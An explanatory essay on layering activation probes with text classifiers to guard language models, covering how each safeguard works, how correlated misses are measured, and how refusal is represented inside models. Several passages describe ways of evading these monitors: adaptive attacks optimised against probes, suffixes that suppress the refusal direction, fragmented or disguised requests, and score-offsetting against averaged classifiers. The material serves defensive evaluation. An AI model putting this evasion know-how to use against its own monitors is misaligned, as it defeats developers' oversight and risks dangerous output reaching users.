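# Pairing activation probes with text classifiers as safeguards for language models

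## What activation-based and text-based safeguards each observe

Companies that offer large language models to the public use safeguards to stop the models from explaining how to do things like make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. One safeguard is training the model to refuse, but determined users often get around it. Developers therefore add monitors that run alongside the protected model, the one that answers users. A text classifier is a separate model that reads the user's prompt, the reply, or both, and scores them for harm. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the numbers the protected model computes internally while it processes the same text. Another internal safeguard, the circuit breaker, changes those numbers instead of reading them. Anthropic and Google have both built systems that pair probes with text classifiers, in the hope that one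 will catch what the other misses. How likely this is depends on how different the two kinds of evidence are.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list up through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update for the token at position t in layer l as

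h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

The attention term, Attn, brings in information from the tokens up to and including position t. The MLP term is the output of a small neural network inside the layer. The resulting list, h, is the activation of that token at that layer, and engineers call the running sum the residual stream. Each list has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and 5,120 in the larger Qwen2.5-32B (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*).

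Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a prompt can carry information from the whole prompt but none from the reply. The model must compute these activations anyway to generate its next token, and it normally discards them.

### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds the products and an offset b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

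p(harmful) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid. Training fits the weights w and the offset b to labelled examples, sometimes only a few hundred, and does not change the protected model.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A harmful prompt with activation (1.5, 0.5) gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82. A harmless prompt with activation (0.5, 1) gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which becomes 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the harmful one. A third prompt with activation (2.5, 2.5) is far from the first, but it also gives 5 − 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and scores 0.82. As Tsatsos points out, a probe's score changes only when activations move along w, not at right angles to it. This helps security because most changes to the activations don't affect the score, but it also means an attacker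 can lower the score by shifting them along just one direction out of thousands, provided that the model can still produce the harmful answer.

Real prompts have many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for combining token scores, such as taking the average, the maximum, or a moving average over the text. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt that is otherwise harmless. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probe designs did badly when they moved from short prompts to long ones.

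Activation probes are attractive because they need little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

A model's activations do seem to contain information about whether a prompt is harmful. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports probes that separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.9 before the model starts to reply. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores between 83% and 99% on three benchmarks. F1 combines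 the share of harmful cases a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. That paper covers one 8-billion-parameter model and leaves resistance to deliberate attack to future work.

### Input, output and exchange classifiers

Developers make a text classifier either by fine-tuning a language model on labelled examples or by prompting an ordinary language model to judge a text. The classifier's blind spots depend more on which text it receives than on how it was made.

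An input classifier reads only the prompt. It can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it has to predict the model's response. If a user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments, there may be little to flag until the model puts them together.

An output classifier reads only the reply, usually while the model is still writing it. It judges the reply regardless of how the user obtained it, which helps against new jailbreaks, but it can misjudge a reply whose meaning depends on the prompt. Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), combined an input classifier with an output classifier. The output classifier handled many common attacks, and the input classifier screened for attempts to get around the output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers later got past both with fragmented requests and replies in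 disguised language.

An exchange classifier scores the prompt, then the reply in batches of tokens as they appear, each time using the prompt as context. Human attackers found serious vulnerabilities in it less than half as often per attempt as in the pair of classifiers it replaced, although it needed about 50% more compute. It has access to all the available text but must interpret that text without access to the protected model's internal activations.

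### One request through the pipeline

A question can appear to be about cooking but be dangerous because the user gave some of the kitchen words a second, chemical meaning earlier in the same prompt.

The input classifier gets the whole prompt, including the passage that sets up the second meaning. Whether it flags the prompt depends on whether it connects that passage with the question. Until the model starts responding, the same is true of the exchange classifier, and the output classifier has no text to classify.

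Next the protected model processes the prompt, layer by layer. Its activations at the last tokens can combine information from the question and the earlier passage, and if the model has inferred what the user is really asking, the activations will probably reflect some of that. The probe scores these activations before the model generates a reply.

Once the model starts writing, the output classifier receives what looks like a recipe, while the exchange classifier also receives the passage that explains it. A probe that runs during generation receives a new activation for each token. If a score crosses its threshold, the system can stop the reply at that point or send the exchange to a classifier that uses more compute.

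| Moment | Input classifier | Output classifier | Exchange classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt arrives | Full prompt | Nothing | Full prompt | Nothing |
| Model processes the prompt | No new text | Nothing | No new text | Activations at each prompt token |
| Model writes the reply | No new text | Reply so far | Prompt and reply so far | Activations at each new token |

Not every probe covers the last row. The Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues describe judge the user's input only.

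The example also shows what each method can miss. A probe depends on what the protected model has understood. According to *Prefix Probing* (2025), a study of lightweight harm detectors, the protected model's safety capability limits any detector that relies on its internal features. This limit matters little when the model cannot understand a request, because it will rarely answer such a request well. A model that knows the chemistry but does not represent it as dangerous is a more serious problem, because it can give a full answer while the probe has little signal to detect.

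A text classifier relies on its own understanding of a message rather than the protected model's, and it is usually a smaller model to keep costs down. It can therefore miss harmful messages that the protected model can decode and the classifier cannot. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no prompt filter running much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The paper concludes that filters outside the model cannot provide safety by themselves. It acknowledges that the models in the proof are contrived, so the theorem does not predict how often a commercial classifier will fail. The theorem also does not show that a probe would succeed where a filter fails, but it does give a reason to want at least one safeguard that uses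 the protected model's own computation.

### Jailbreaks, error rates and levels of access

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a domain, because someone pursuing a dangerous project needs many answers and can reuse the same strategy to get them.

A safeguard's false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic it flags, and its recall is the share of harmful cases it catches. Recall means little without the false positive rate, since a safeguard that flags everything has perfect recall. On a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 wrongly flagged exchanges a day, and 0.1% means 1,000.

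AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it can hide how a classifier performs at the thresholds used in practice. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. The probes matched medium-sized language models on the same task in AUROC, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. Neither result would justify blocking users on one score alone. A probe used as a first filter, whose flags only trigger a closer look, can run at a much higher false positive rate and catch far more cases.

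Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, but the same threshold caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts from another, depending on the model.

The usual measure for deliberate attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer past the safeguards. It depends on who is attacking and on what counts as a harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues counted a reply obtained by their human attackers as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's reply. A stricter or looser threshold would change the rate even if the safeguards stayed the same.

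A safeguard's performance also depends on what the attacker can see. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little beyond the ability to send queries, with grey-box attacks in between. For a guarded language model, a white-box attacker has the weights and can calculate how each change to a prompt would move the probe's score. A grey-box attacker sees some scores. A black-box attacker, like an ordinary customer, sees replies and refusals and may not know which safeguard caused a refusal. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the safeguard it must pass. A safeguard that does well against old jailbreaks may do much worse against adaptive attacks, and results from different levels of access are not directly comparable.

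### Why pairing might help, and why it might not

Pairing a probe with a text classifier saves compute, because the probe uses very little and can watch all traffic, leaving only the suspicious part for the classifier. The claim that the two also provide different evidence is less obvious but has some support. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a text classifier to their probe improved results even when the classifier was worse than the probe on its own, which would be hard to explain if both made the same mistakes. However, their test sets consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with only about 100 additional adversarial cases. Cunningham and colleagues studied real jailbreak attempts and found that the scores of their probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two text classifiers did, although all of them learned from the same kind of data. This is better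 evidence, but it is still limited because two text classifiers from one company with one training recipe are likely to agree unusually closely.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post for general readers, claims that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. In an earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might be relatively weaker under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating. Their harmful test cases were about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions and about 2,500 prompts that people had aimed at other systems, so the tests included no direct attacks on the probes.

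Probes and text classifiers often learn from the same labels. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o both to generate the training examples and to label the evaluation sets, with human checks on a sample. If the labels miss a type of harm, both safeguards learn to let it through, and a test set labelled by the same source will not expose the gap.

Another problem is that the probe and the text classifier both draw on the same text. Once the model's weights are fixed, the text up to a token determines the activation at that token, so a sufficiently capable reader who had the whole conversation and knew the weights could work out anything the probe detects. The probe does, however, have access to the results of a large computation that the text classifier did not perform. If it ignores most of that computation and responds to alarming words instead, it duplicates a simple text filter.

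Some probes respond to how a request is worded rather than whether it is harmful. Wang and colleagues trained probes that scored above 98% on data like their training data, then tested them on unfamiliar harmful prompts. The best probe caught 43% of them and the worst caught none. The researchers also had a language model make harmful requests harmless while keeping their sentence structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". The probes still flagged most of these rewrites. When the researchers paraphrased the rewrites to remove phrasing typical of harmful requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. A classifier that only counts words did nearly as well as the probes on the original data.

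That result counts against those probes more than against probes in general. Their training data combined harmful questions from one collection with everyday instructions from another, and a classifier can learn to separate such sets by style. Tsatsos used a fairer set, XSTest, in which harmless and harmful prompts share alarming words ("kill a Python process" and "kill a person"). The probes beat the best text-only baseline on XSTest by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a second collection, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes therefore used information beyond the wording, but they also relied on the wording quite a lot.

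The baselines in both studies counted words or characters, but the text classifiers that companies deploy are language models, which interpret text far better. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception, surveys earlier comparisons of probes with language-model monitors and reports mixed results. Even if one clearly performed better, that would not establish whether pairing them helps, because two safeguards with the same recall can miss the same attacks or entirely different ones.

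## How to measure whether two safeguards fail on the same attacks

Suppose a company runs the same 1,000 attacks against an activation probe and a text classifier, and each misses 100. The number of attacks that get past both could be anywhere from zero, if the two safeguards miss entirely different attacks, to 100, if they miss the same ones and the pair is no better than either alone. To find the number, the company has to run both safeguards on every attack and count the attacks that both miss.

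### Joint bypass rate, conditional miss rate and correlation

The joint bypass rate is the share of all attacks that both safeguards miss. The conditional miss rate is the share of one safeguard's misses that the other also misses. If one safeguard misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and the other misses 37 of those 100, the joint bypass rate is 3.7% and the conditional miss rate is 37%. A company that already has one safeguard and is considering a second will probably care more about the conditional miss rate, because it is the fraction of current failures that would remain.

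The correlation of misses, r, describes the overlap on a scale that takes account of how often each safeguard fails. Give each attack a 1 if a safeguard misses it and a 0 if the safeguard catches it. Two safeguards produce two columns of ones and zeros, and r is the ordinary correlation between the columns. If the miss rates are p and q, the columns have standard deviations √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)), and their covariance is the joint bypass rate minus pq. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so

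joint bypass rate = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

With p = q = 10%, pq is 1% and the square root is 9%. The joint bypass rate is then 1% if r = 0, 3.7% if r = 0.3, and 10% if r = 1. Even a correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the number of attacks that get through, compared with no correlation. The second safeguard is still worth having at r = 0.3, since it cuts the miss rate from 10% to 3.7%.

Simply multiplying the two miss rates assumes that r = 0. This assumption is tempting because it makes layered safeguards look extremely powerful. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which every safety technique fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, ten of these techniques all fail together only once in ten billion cases.

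### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known warning against assuming that failures are independent comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking the majority answer. They assumed the teams would make different mistakes, so they expected the combined result to be very reliable.

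In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed at once.

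Even versions from different universities could fail on many of the same inputs. Version 8 failed on 323 inputs, and version 20 failed on 936, including all 323 that version 8 failed on. If the failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3.

The correlation for this pair is only about 0.59, even though version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Version 8 would have been some use as a backup for version 20, because it gave the right answer on about 65% of the inputs that defeated version 20. The correlation falls short of 1 because the two columns can't match perfectly when one contains more ones than the other. For p no larger than q, the highest possible value is

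r(max) = √(p(1−q) / (q(1−p)))

which for these two programs is 0.59. A probe that misses 2% of attacks and a text classifier that misses 20% can have a correlation of at most 0.29, and at that value the classifier catches nothing that the probe misses. Anyone who reports r for safeguards with unequal miss rates should therefore report this ceiling or both conditional miss rates alongside it.

Critics objected that more disciplined development would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a NASA-led group had reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs. They added that many of the coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the programs. Two different mechanisms can therefore fail on the same input, which weakens the usual argument that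 probes and text classifiers are independent because they work differently.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had tested and did not claim that redundancy is useless. But their result seems to extend to programs written by AI. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents and again found substantial common failure.

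### Hard attacks and shared blind spots

Misses can also overlap because some attacks are harder than others. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and each safeguard misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each safeguard misses 91% of those. Each safeguard then misses 10% of attacks overall. If the misses are independent within each group, the pair misses about 8.3% of attacks, and r is 0.81. If the company removed the hard attacks from its test set, r would fall to zero without any change to the safeguards.

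In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tried to separate shared blind spots from differences in how easily each question draws a harmful answer. They tested seven safeguards, including two probes and a text classifier, on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. As a baseline, they ran the same automated attack twice on the unguarded model, using 100 harmful questions. Whether a question yielded a harmful answer had a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs. They then attacked each safeguard separately, and none of the 21 pairs had a correlation measurably above that baseline. A high correlation between two safeguards may therefore mostly reflect which questions the model answers easily.

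Safeguards that use different evidence can fail almost independently on a fixed test set. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards for AI agents on 560 dangerous actions, such as deleting a production database. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% that independence predicts. Their misses had a correlation of about 0.43. A list of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the actions, but the list and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

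That is encouraging for pairing different kinds of safeguards, though neither of these is a probe. The rules also had an advantage, because developers had tuned or patched them using two of the three test sets. On the third, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions.

Yang also found that a safeguard can improve without helping the system it belongs to. Adding a set of rules for cloud services cut the rule list's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, under a stricter definition of a miss. But the extra rules caught no dangerous actions that any group of three judges had let through.

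### Ranked scores and missed attacks

Researchers often report how closely two safeguards' scores agree instead of how often they miss the same attacks. For example, Cunningham and colleagues' evidence that probes complement text classifiers uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two safeguards rank the attacks from least to most suspicious. The correlation depends on the whole ranking, whereas misses depend only on which attacks score below the threshold.

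The rank correlation between two safeguards' scores doesn't show how many attacks both miss. Suppose two safeguards each score 100 attacks and miss the ten they score lowest. If their rankings are identical except that the first safeguard's lowest ten swap places, in order, with the next ten in the second's ranking, the rank correlation is 0.99, but no attack gets past both. If they instead rank the same ten attacks lowest, in the same order, and rank the other 90 in opposite orders, the correlation falls to −0.46, even though they miss exactly the same attacks.

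These examples are extreme, and in practice safeguards with a low rank correlation will often share fewer misses. But this pattern may not hold at the end of the scale that matters for security. Anyone who has the scores can apply the thresholds and count the shared misses directly.

### False positives for the whole system

A fair comparison must also hold the whole system's false positive rate fixed. If either of two safeguards can block a message, an attack gets through only when both miss it, but a harmless message is blocked when either one flags it. Two safeguards, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, can together block almost 0.2% of harmless traffic.

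A single text classifier would also catch more attacks if it could block 0.2% of harmless traffic instead of 0.1%, so comparing a pair at 0.2% with a single classifier at 0.1% overstates the benefit of pairing. For a fair comparison, researchers can raise the pair's thresholds until the two together flag 0.1%, then measure the joint bypass rate. Cunningham and colleagues compared single classifiers and combinations with each system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Changing the thresholds changes p, q and r, so a correlation measured at one setting does not carry over to another.

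The combined system's refusal rate on harmless prompts also needs to be measured directly. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each safeguard that had an adjustable threshold to block 1% of one collection of ordinary instructions. On other harmless prompts, measurements of the individual safeguards implied that all seven together would refuse 60%, but the combined system refused 83%.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a miss. Some of Yang's safeguards could send an action to a human for review, and one judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Counting these referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions. If nobody is available to review the referrals, counting them as catches makes the safeguard look better than it is.

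### Parallel blocking, averaging and cascades

The joint bypass formula gives the miss rate when both safeguards examine everything and either can block, which engineers call parallel blocking. Companies also combine safeguards in ways that lead to quite different results from the same two sets of misses.

One alternative is to average the scores. Each classifier calculates a raw score before squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1, and the system computes

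z = αz₁ + (1−α)z₂

where α sets how much weight the first classifier gets. The system blocks a message if z is above a threshold. The values of p, q and r are not enough to work out the miss rate, because the size of each score now matters as well as which side of a threshold it falls on.

For example, parallel blocking might need a threshold of 4 on both safeguards to meet a false positive target, while averaging might meet the same target with a threshold of 3, because harmless messages seldom score high on both. Averaging would then stop an attack that scores 3.5 on each safeguard, which parallel blocking would miss. But it would let through an attack that scores 5 on one safeguard and 0 on the other, because the average is 2.5, even though parallel blocking would stop it. An attacker may therefore be able to get past averaging by offsetting a high score on one safeguard with a very low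 score on the other.

A cascade sends every message to a cheap first stage and only the messages it flags to a more expensive second stage. If the first stage passes an attack, the second stage never sees it. The miss rate is

p + (1−p)m

where p is the first stage's miss rate and m is the share of escalated attacks that get through afterwards. A first stage that misses 2% of attacks, followed by a second stage that misses 10% of what it receives, gives 2% + 98% × 10% = 11.8%. No second stage can bring the total below 2%.

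When the second stage decides alone, an attack succeeds if either stage misses it. For given individual miss rates, more correlation between the stages' misses therefore lowers the combined miss rate instead of raising it. The following table uses a 10% miss rate for each safeguard at fixed thresholds.

| Correlation of misses | Conditional miss rate | Miss rate with parallel blocking | Miss rate in a cascade |
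|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The cascade performs badly here because its first stage escalates too little traffic. In practice, engineers set the first stage to flag much more, which lowers its miss rate and requires only some extra computing. A harmless message gets blocked only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can also use a lower threshold than it could on its own. At the same overall false positive rate, a cascade might then catch more attacks than its second stage would alone. But a company that adds a probe as a filter for an existing text classifier and leaves the classifier's threshold unchanged saves money without detecting more attacks. To detect more, it has to lower that threshold or use the probe's score in the final decision.

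In a cascade, the second stage scores only the traffic that the first stage flags. This makes it difficult to measure from ordinary records how often both stages miss the same attacks, because there are no second-stage scores for the attacks that the first stage missed. Researchers have to run both stages on the full set of attacks.

### Ensembles that change the model

*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two groups of defences for models that accept both images and text. Defences in the first group, such as safety reminders and additional safety training, made the model more likely to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. Defences in the second, such as asking the model to identify the user's intention before it answers, helped it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The paper compared combinations of defences within each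 group and across the two. It confusingly calls combinations within a group "inter-mechanism" and combinations across the groups "intra-mechanism".

On one benchmark, the smaller of the two main models refused 6% of harmful requests with no added defence. It refused 15% when its instructions included examples of good refusals, and 20% after safety training. These two defences belong to the same group, and with both, the model refused 60% of harmful requests and still answered 90% of harmless ones. With two defences from different groups, a safety reminder and the intention step, it refused 36% of harmful requests and answered 97% of harmless ones. Long and colleagues conclude that combining defences of the same kind strengthens their shared effect, while combining different kinds better balances safety and helpfulness.

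The joint bypass formula can't explain the 60% figure, because two separate blockers that stop 15% and 20% of attacks can stop at most 35% together, even if they never stop the same attack. These defences did better because both change how the model responds, so each affects how well the other works. Circuit breakers raise the same issue because they alter both the activations that a probe reads and the reply that an output classifier reads. Miss rates measured separately may therefore be a poor guide to the miss rate of the combination.

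The study is weak evidence on whether a probe and a text classifier complement each other. Long and colleagues excluded external filters, used fixed sets of requests and did not measure how often two defences missed the same requests. Their combinations also refused different amounts of harmless traffic, so some of the difference between 60% and 36% may come from refusing more requests overall.

### How the choice of attacks distorts the result

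In the opening example, the probe and the text classifier each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, and they share 37 of those misses. Suppose the researchers have only the 100 attacks that got past the text classifier, perhaps because testers targeted it and submitted only their successes. On this set the text classifier catches nothing and the probe catches 63%, even though each catches 90% of the full set. If the testers had targeted the probe instead, the probe would catch nothing and the text classifier would catch 63%.

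If researchers collect only attacks that one safeguard missed, they can estimate the other safeguard's conditional miss rate, which is the share of those attacks that it also misses. They can't calculate a correlation between the two safeguards' misses, because the first safeguard's result is the same for every attack. For a fair comparison, researchers need attacks that weren't selected for beating either safeguard, or separate results for attacks developed against each one.

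Researchers who develop separate attacks against each safeguard can also overstate how often both fail together if they compare harmful questions instead of prompts. Attackers might find one prompt that gets a dangerous answer past the probe and a different prompt that gets the same answer past the text classifier. A comparison by question would count this as a failure of both safeguards, even if each would have caught the prompt that got past the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish failures on the same question from failures on the same prompt, and admit that an earlier version of their paper confused the two. They compare the 21 pairs by question, so their results do not show how often a single prompt gets past both safeguards.

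Small samples can also hide joint bypasses. If nothing gets past both safeguards in n independent trials, the true joint bypass rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the true rate is x, the chance of seeing no joint bypasses is (1−x)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when x is about 3/n. Zero joint bypasses in 100 attacks is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. With only 50 attacks, a pair whose true joint bypass rate is 3.7% has about a 15% chance of showing no joint bypasses.

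The trials must be independent for this to work. A thousand versions of the same jailbreak with different harmful questions are likely to succeed or fail together, so they may provide little more evidence than a few independent trials.

Better safeguards make independence harder to confirm. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, both will miss the same attack 0.01% of the time. To support a rate that low, researchers would need to run about 30,000 independent attacks without any getting past both safeguards. Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about software whose failure could kill people in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluding that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software needs.

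### Why fixed attacks do not predict adaptive attacks

A correlation measured on a set of attacks applies only to that set, even if the set is large and carefully chosen. An adaptive attacker changes the set by discarding failed attempts and building on successful ones. If 1% of attacks get past both of two independent safeguards, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. If that attack also works on other questions, the attacker can reuse it, and most of their later attempts will pass both safeguards. The original correlation of zero, though accurate for the test set, would not predict what this attacker can do.

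Testing on old jailbreaks can also underestimate how well two safeguards work together. Their misses may be highly correlated simply because those jailbreaks were good. An adaptive attacker might find that every change that lowers the probe's score makes the text more obviously harmful, so that beating both safeguards is much harder than one would expect from the old attacks. A test set can reveal this conflict only if someone has tried to beat both safeguards with one attack.

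Alotaibi and Ahmed found that success rates varied widely among attackers who knew which safeguard they faced. One automated attack succeeded on 74% of questions against the unguarded model and 3% against the text classifier. A different attack got past the same classifier on 19% of questions with one thirtieth of the search budget. One of their probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the prompts optimised against it. These results come from old, small models, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial systems.

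They also attacked all the safeguards together. Wherever they had enough data to compare, more attacks succeeded than the separate measurements had predicted. For a probe and a text classifier, the equivalent test is to give an attacker realistic access to the complete system and have them look for a single attack that gets past both.

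## Whether probes fail when the model's own refusal fails

A jailbreak does harm only if the model answers it, so a probe is most useful against attacks that get past the model's own refusal. The probe may also be most likely to miss these attacks, because it relies on activations from the same model that the attack manipulated.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a model, which refuses 950 of them and complies with the other 50. A probe that perfectly predicts refusal flags the 950, which gives it a recall of 95%, but it misses every attempt that worked. Another probe with the same recall might catch all 50 successful attempts and miss only 50 that the model refused anyway. A real probe could resemble either one, depending on whether the model represents a request as harmful separately from its decision to refuse.

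### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

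They did this at every layer for each of the marker tokens that follow the user's instruction, and kept the vector that best controlled refusal, which they called the refusal direction.

Erasing the part of every activation along r made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests start answering them. Adding r to the activations on harmless requests made the models refuse those too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses might strain the body.

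Ordinary customers can't edit activations, but they can write prompts that have a similar effect. In Qwen 1.8B, a small model, adding an adversarial suffix to harmful requests reduced the activations along r until they resembled those for harmless requests. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. With the suffix added, the heads that normally contributed most to r drew mostly on the suffix instead of the request. This experiment covered only one model and one suffix.

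A linear probe trained on the same instructions and token positions used to find r could learn weights close to r. An attack that suppressed r would then defeat both the probe and the refusal. But Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that r might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They can't tell which from their training data, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones.

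Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes research by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering with any of them had much the same effect. Some components of refusal remained after the researchers removed a direction, so an attack that suppresses one component might leave another for a probe to detect.

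### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

Separating harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the reply, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn.

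At the end of the request, the model's activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model would refuse it. By the last token before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, although in Llama-2 this happened only in the later layers. Removing the markers between these two points cut Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%, which suggests that much of the decision to refuse forms at those markers.

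Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last token before the reply. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

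Since both directions can cause refusal, the researchers needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. A model should answer "No" for a harmless request, and a refusal might also begin with "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Yes", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The detailed results are for Qwen2, but the other models behaved similarly.

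These interventions are stronger evidence than the grouping of activations, because they changed the model's judgement of harm. They also suggest how a probe could keep working during a jailbreak. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates usually lowered the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. But persuasion attacks, which reword a request to make it seem justified, sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well.

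### Probes for harm and probes for refusal

Developers can train a probe to predict whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse it. A refusal probe should miss successful jailbreaks, because they are requests that the model doesn't refuse. The more accurately the probe predicts refusal, the fewer successful jailbreaks it flags. It could still help if it detected a component of refusal that the attack had left intact, but it would then be a poor predictor of what the model does.

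A harm probe can flag a harmful request that the model is about to answer. However, if the probe is trained only on harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, it may learn to detect refusal instead of harm. Adding harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses would make refusal a less reliable signal of harm in the training data.

The token position a probe reads also matters. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested harm probes that read only the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues had found mainly a refusal signal. The probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests in three models. When Doda put the same requests inside jailbreak templates, recall fell to between 64% and 87%.

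The signal was often still present earlier in the prompt. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and the same probe flagged the request's own tokens in all 279. Using the highest score in the prompt flagged every jailbreak, but also every harmless prompt from XSTest. A model of how activations change across the prompt caught 90% to 95% of the missed jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts, while the original probes flagged 23% to 36% of them. Doda counted jailbreaks whether or not they worked, so these figures don't measure recall on successful attacks.

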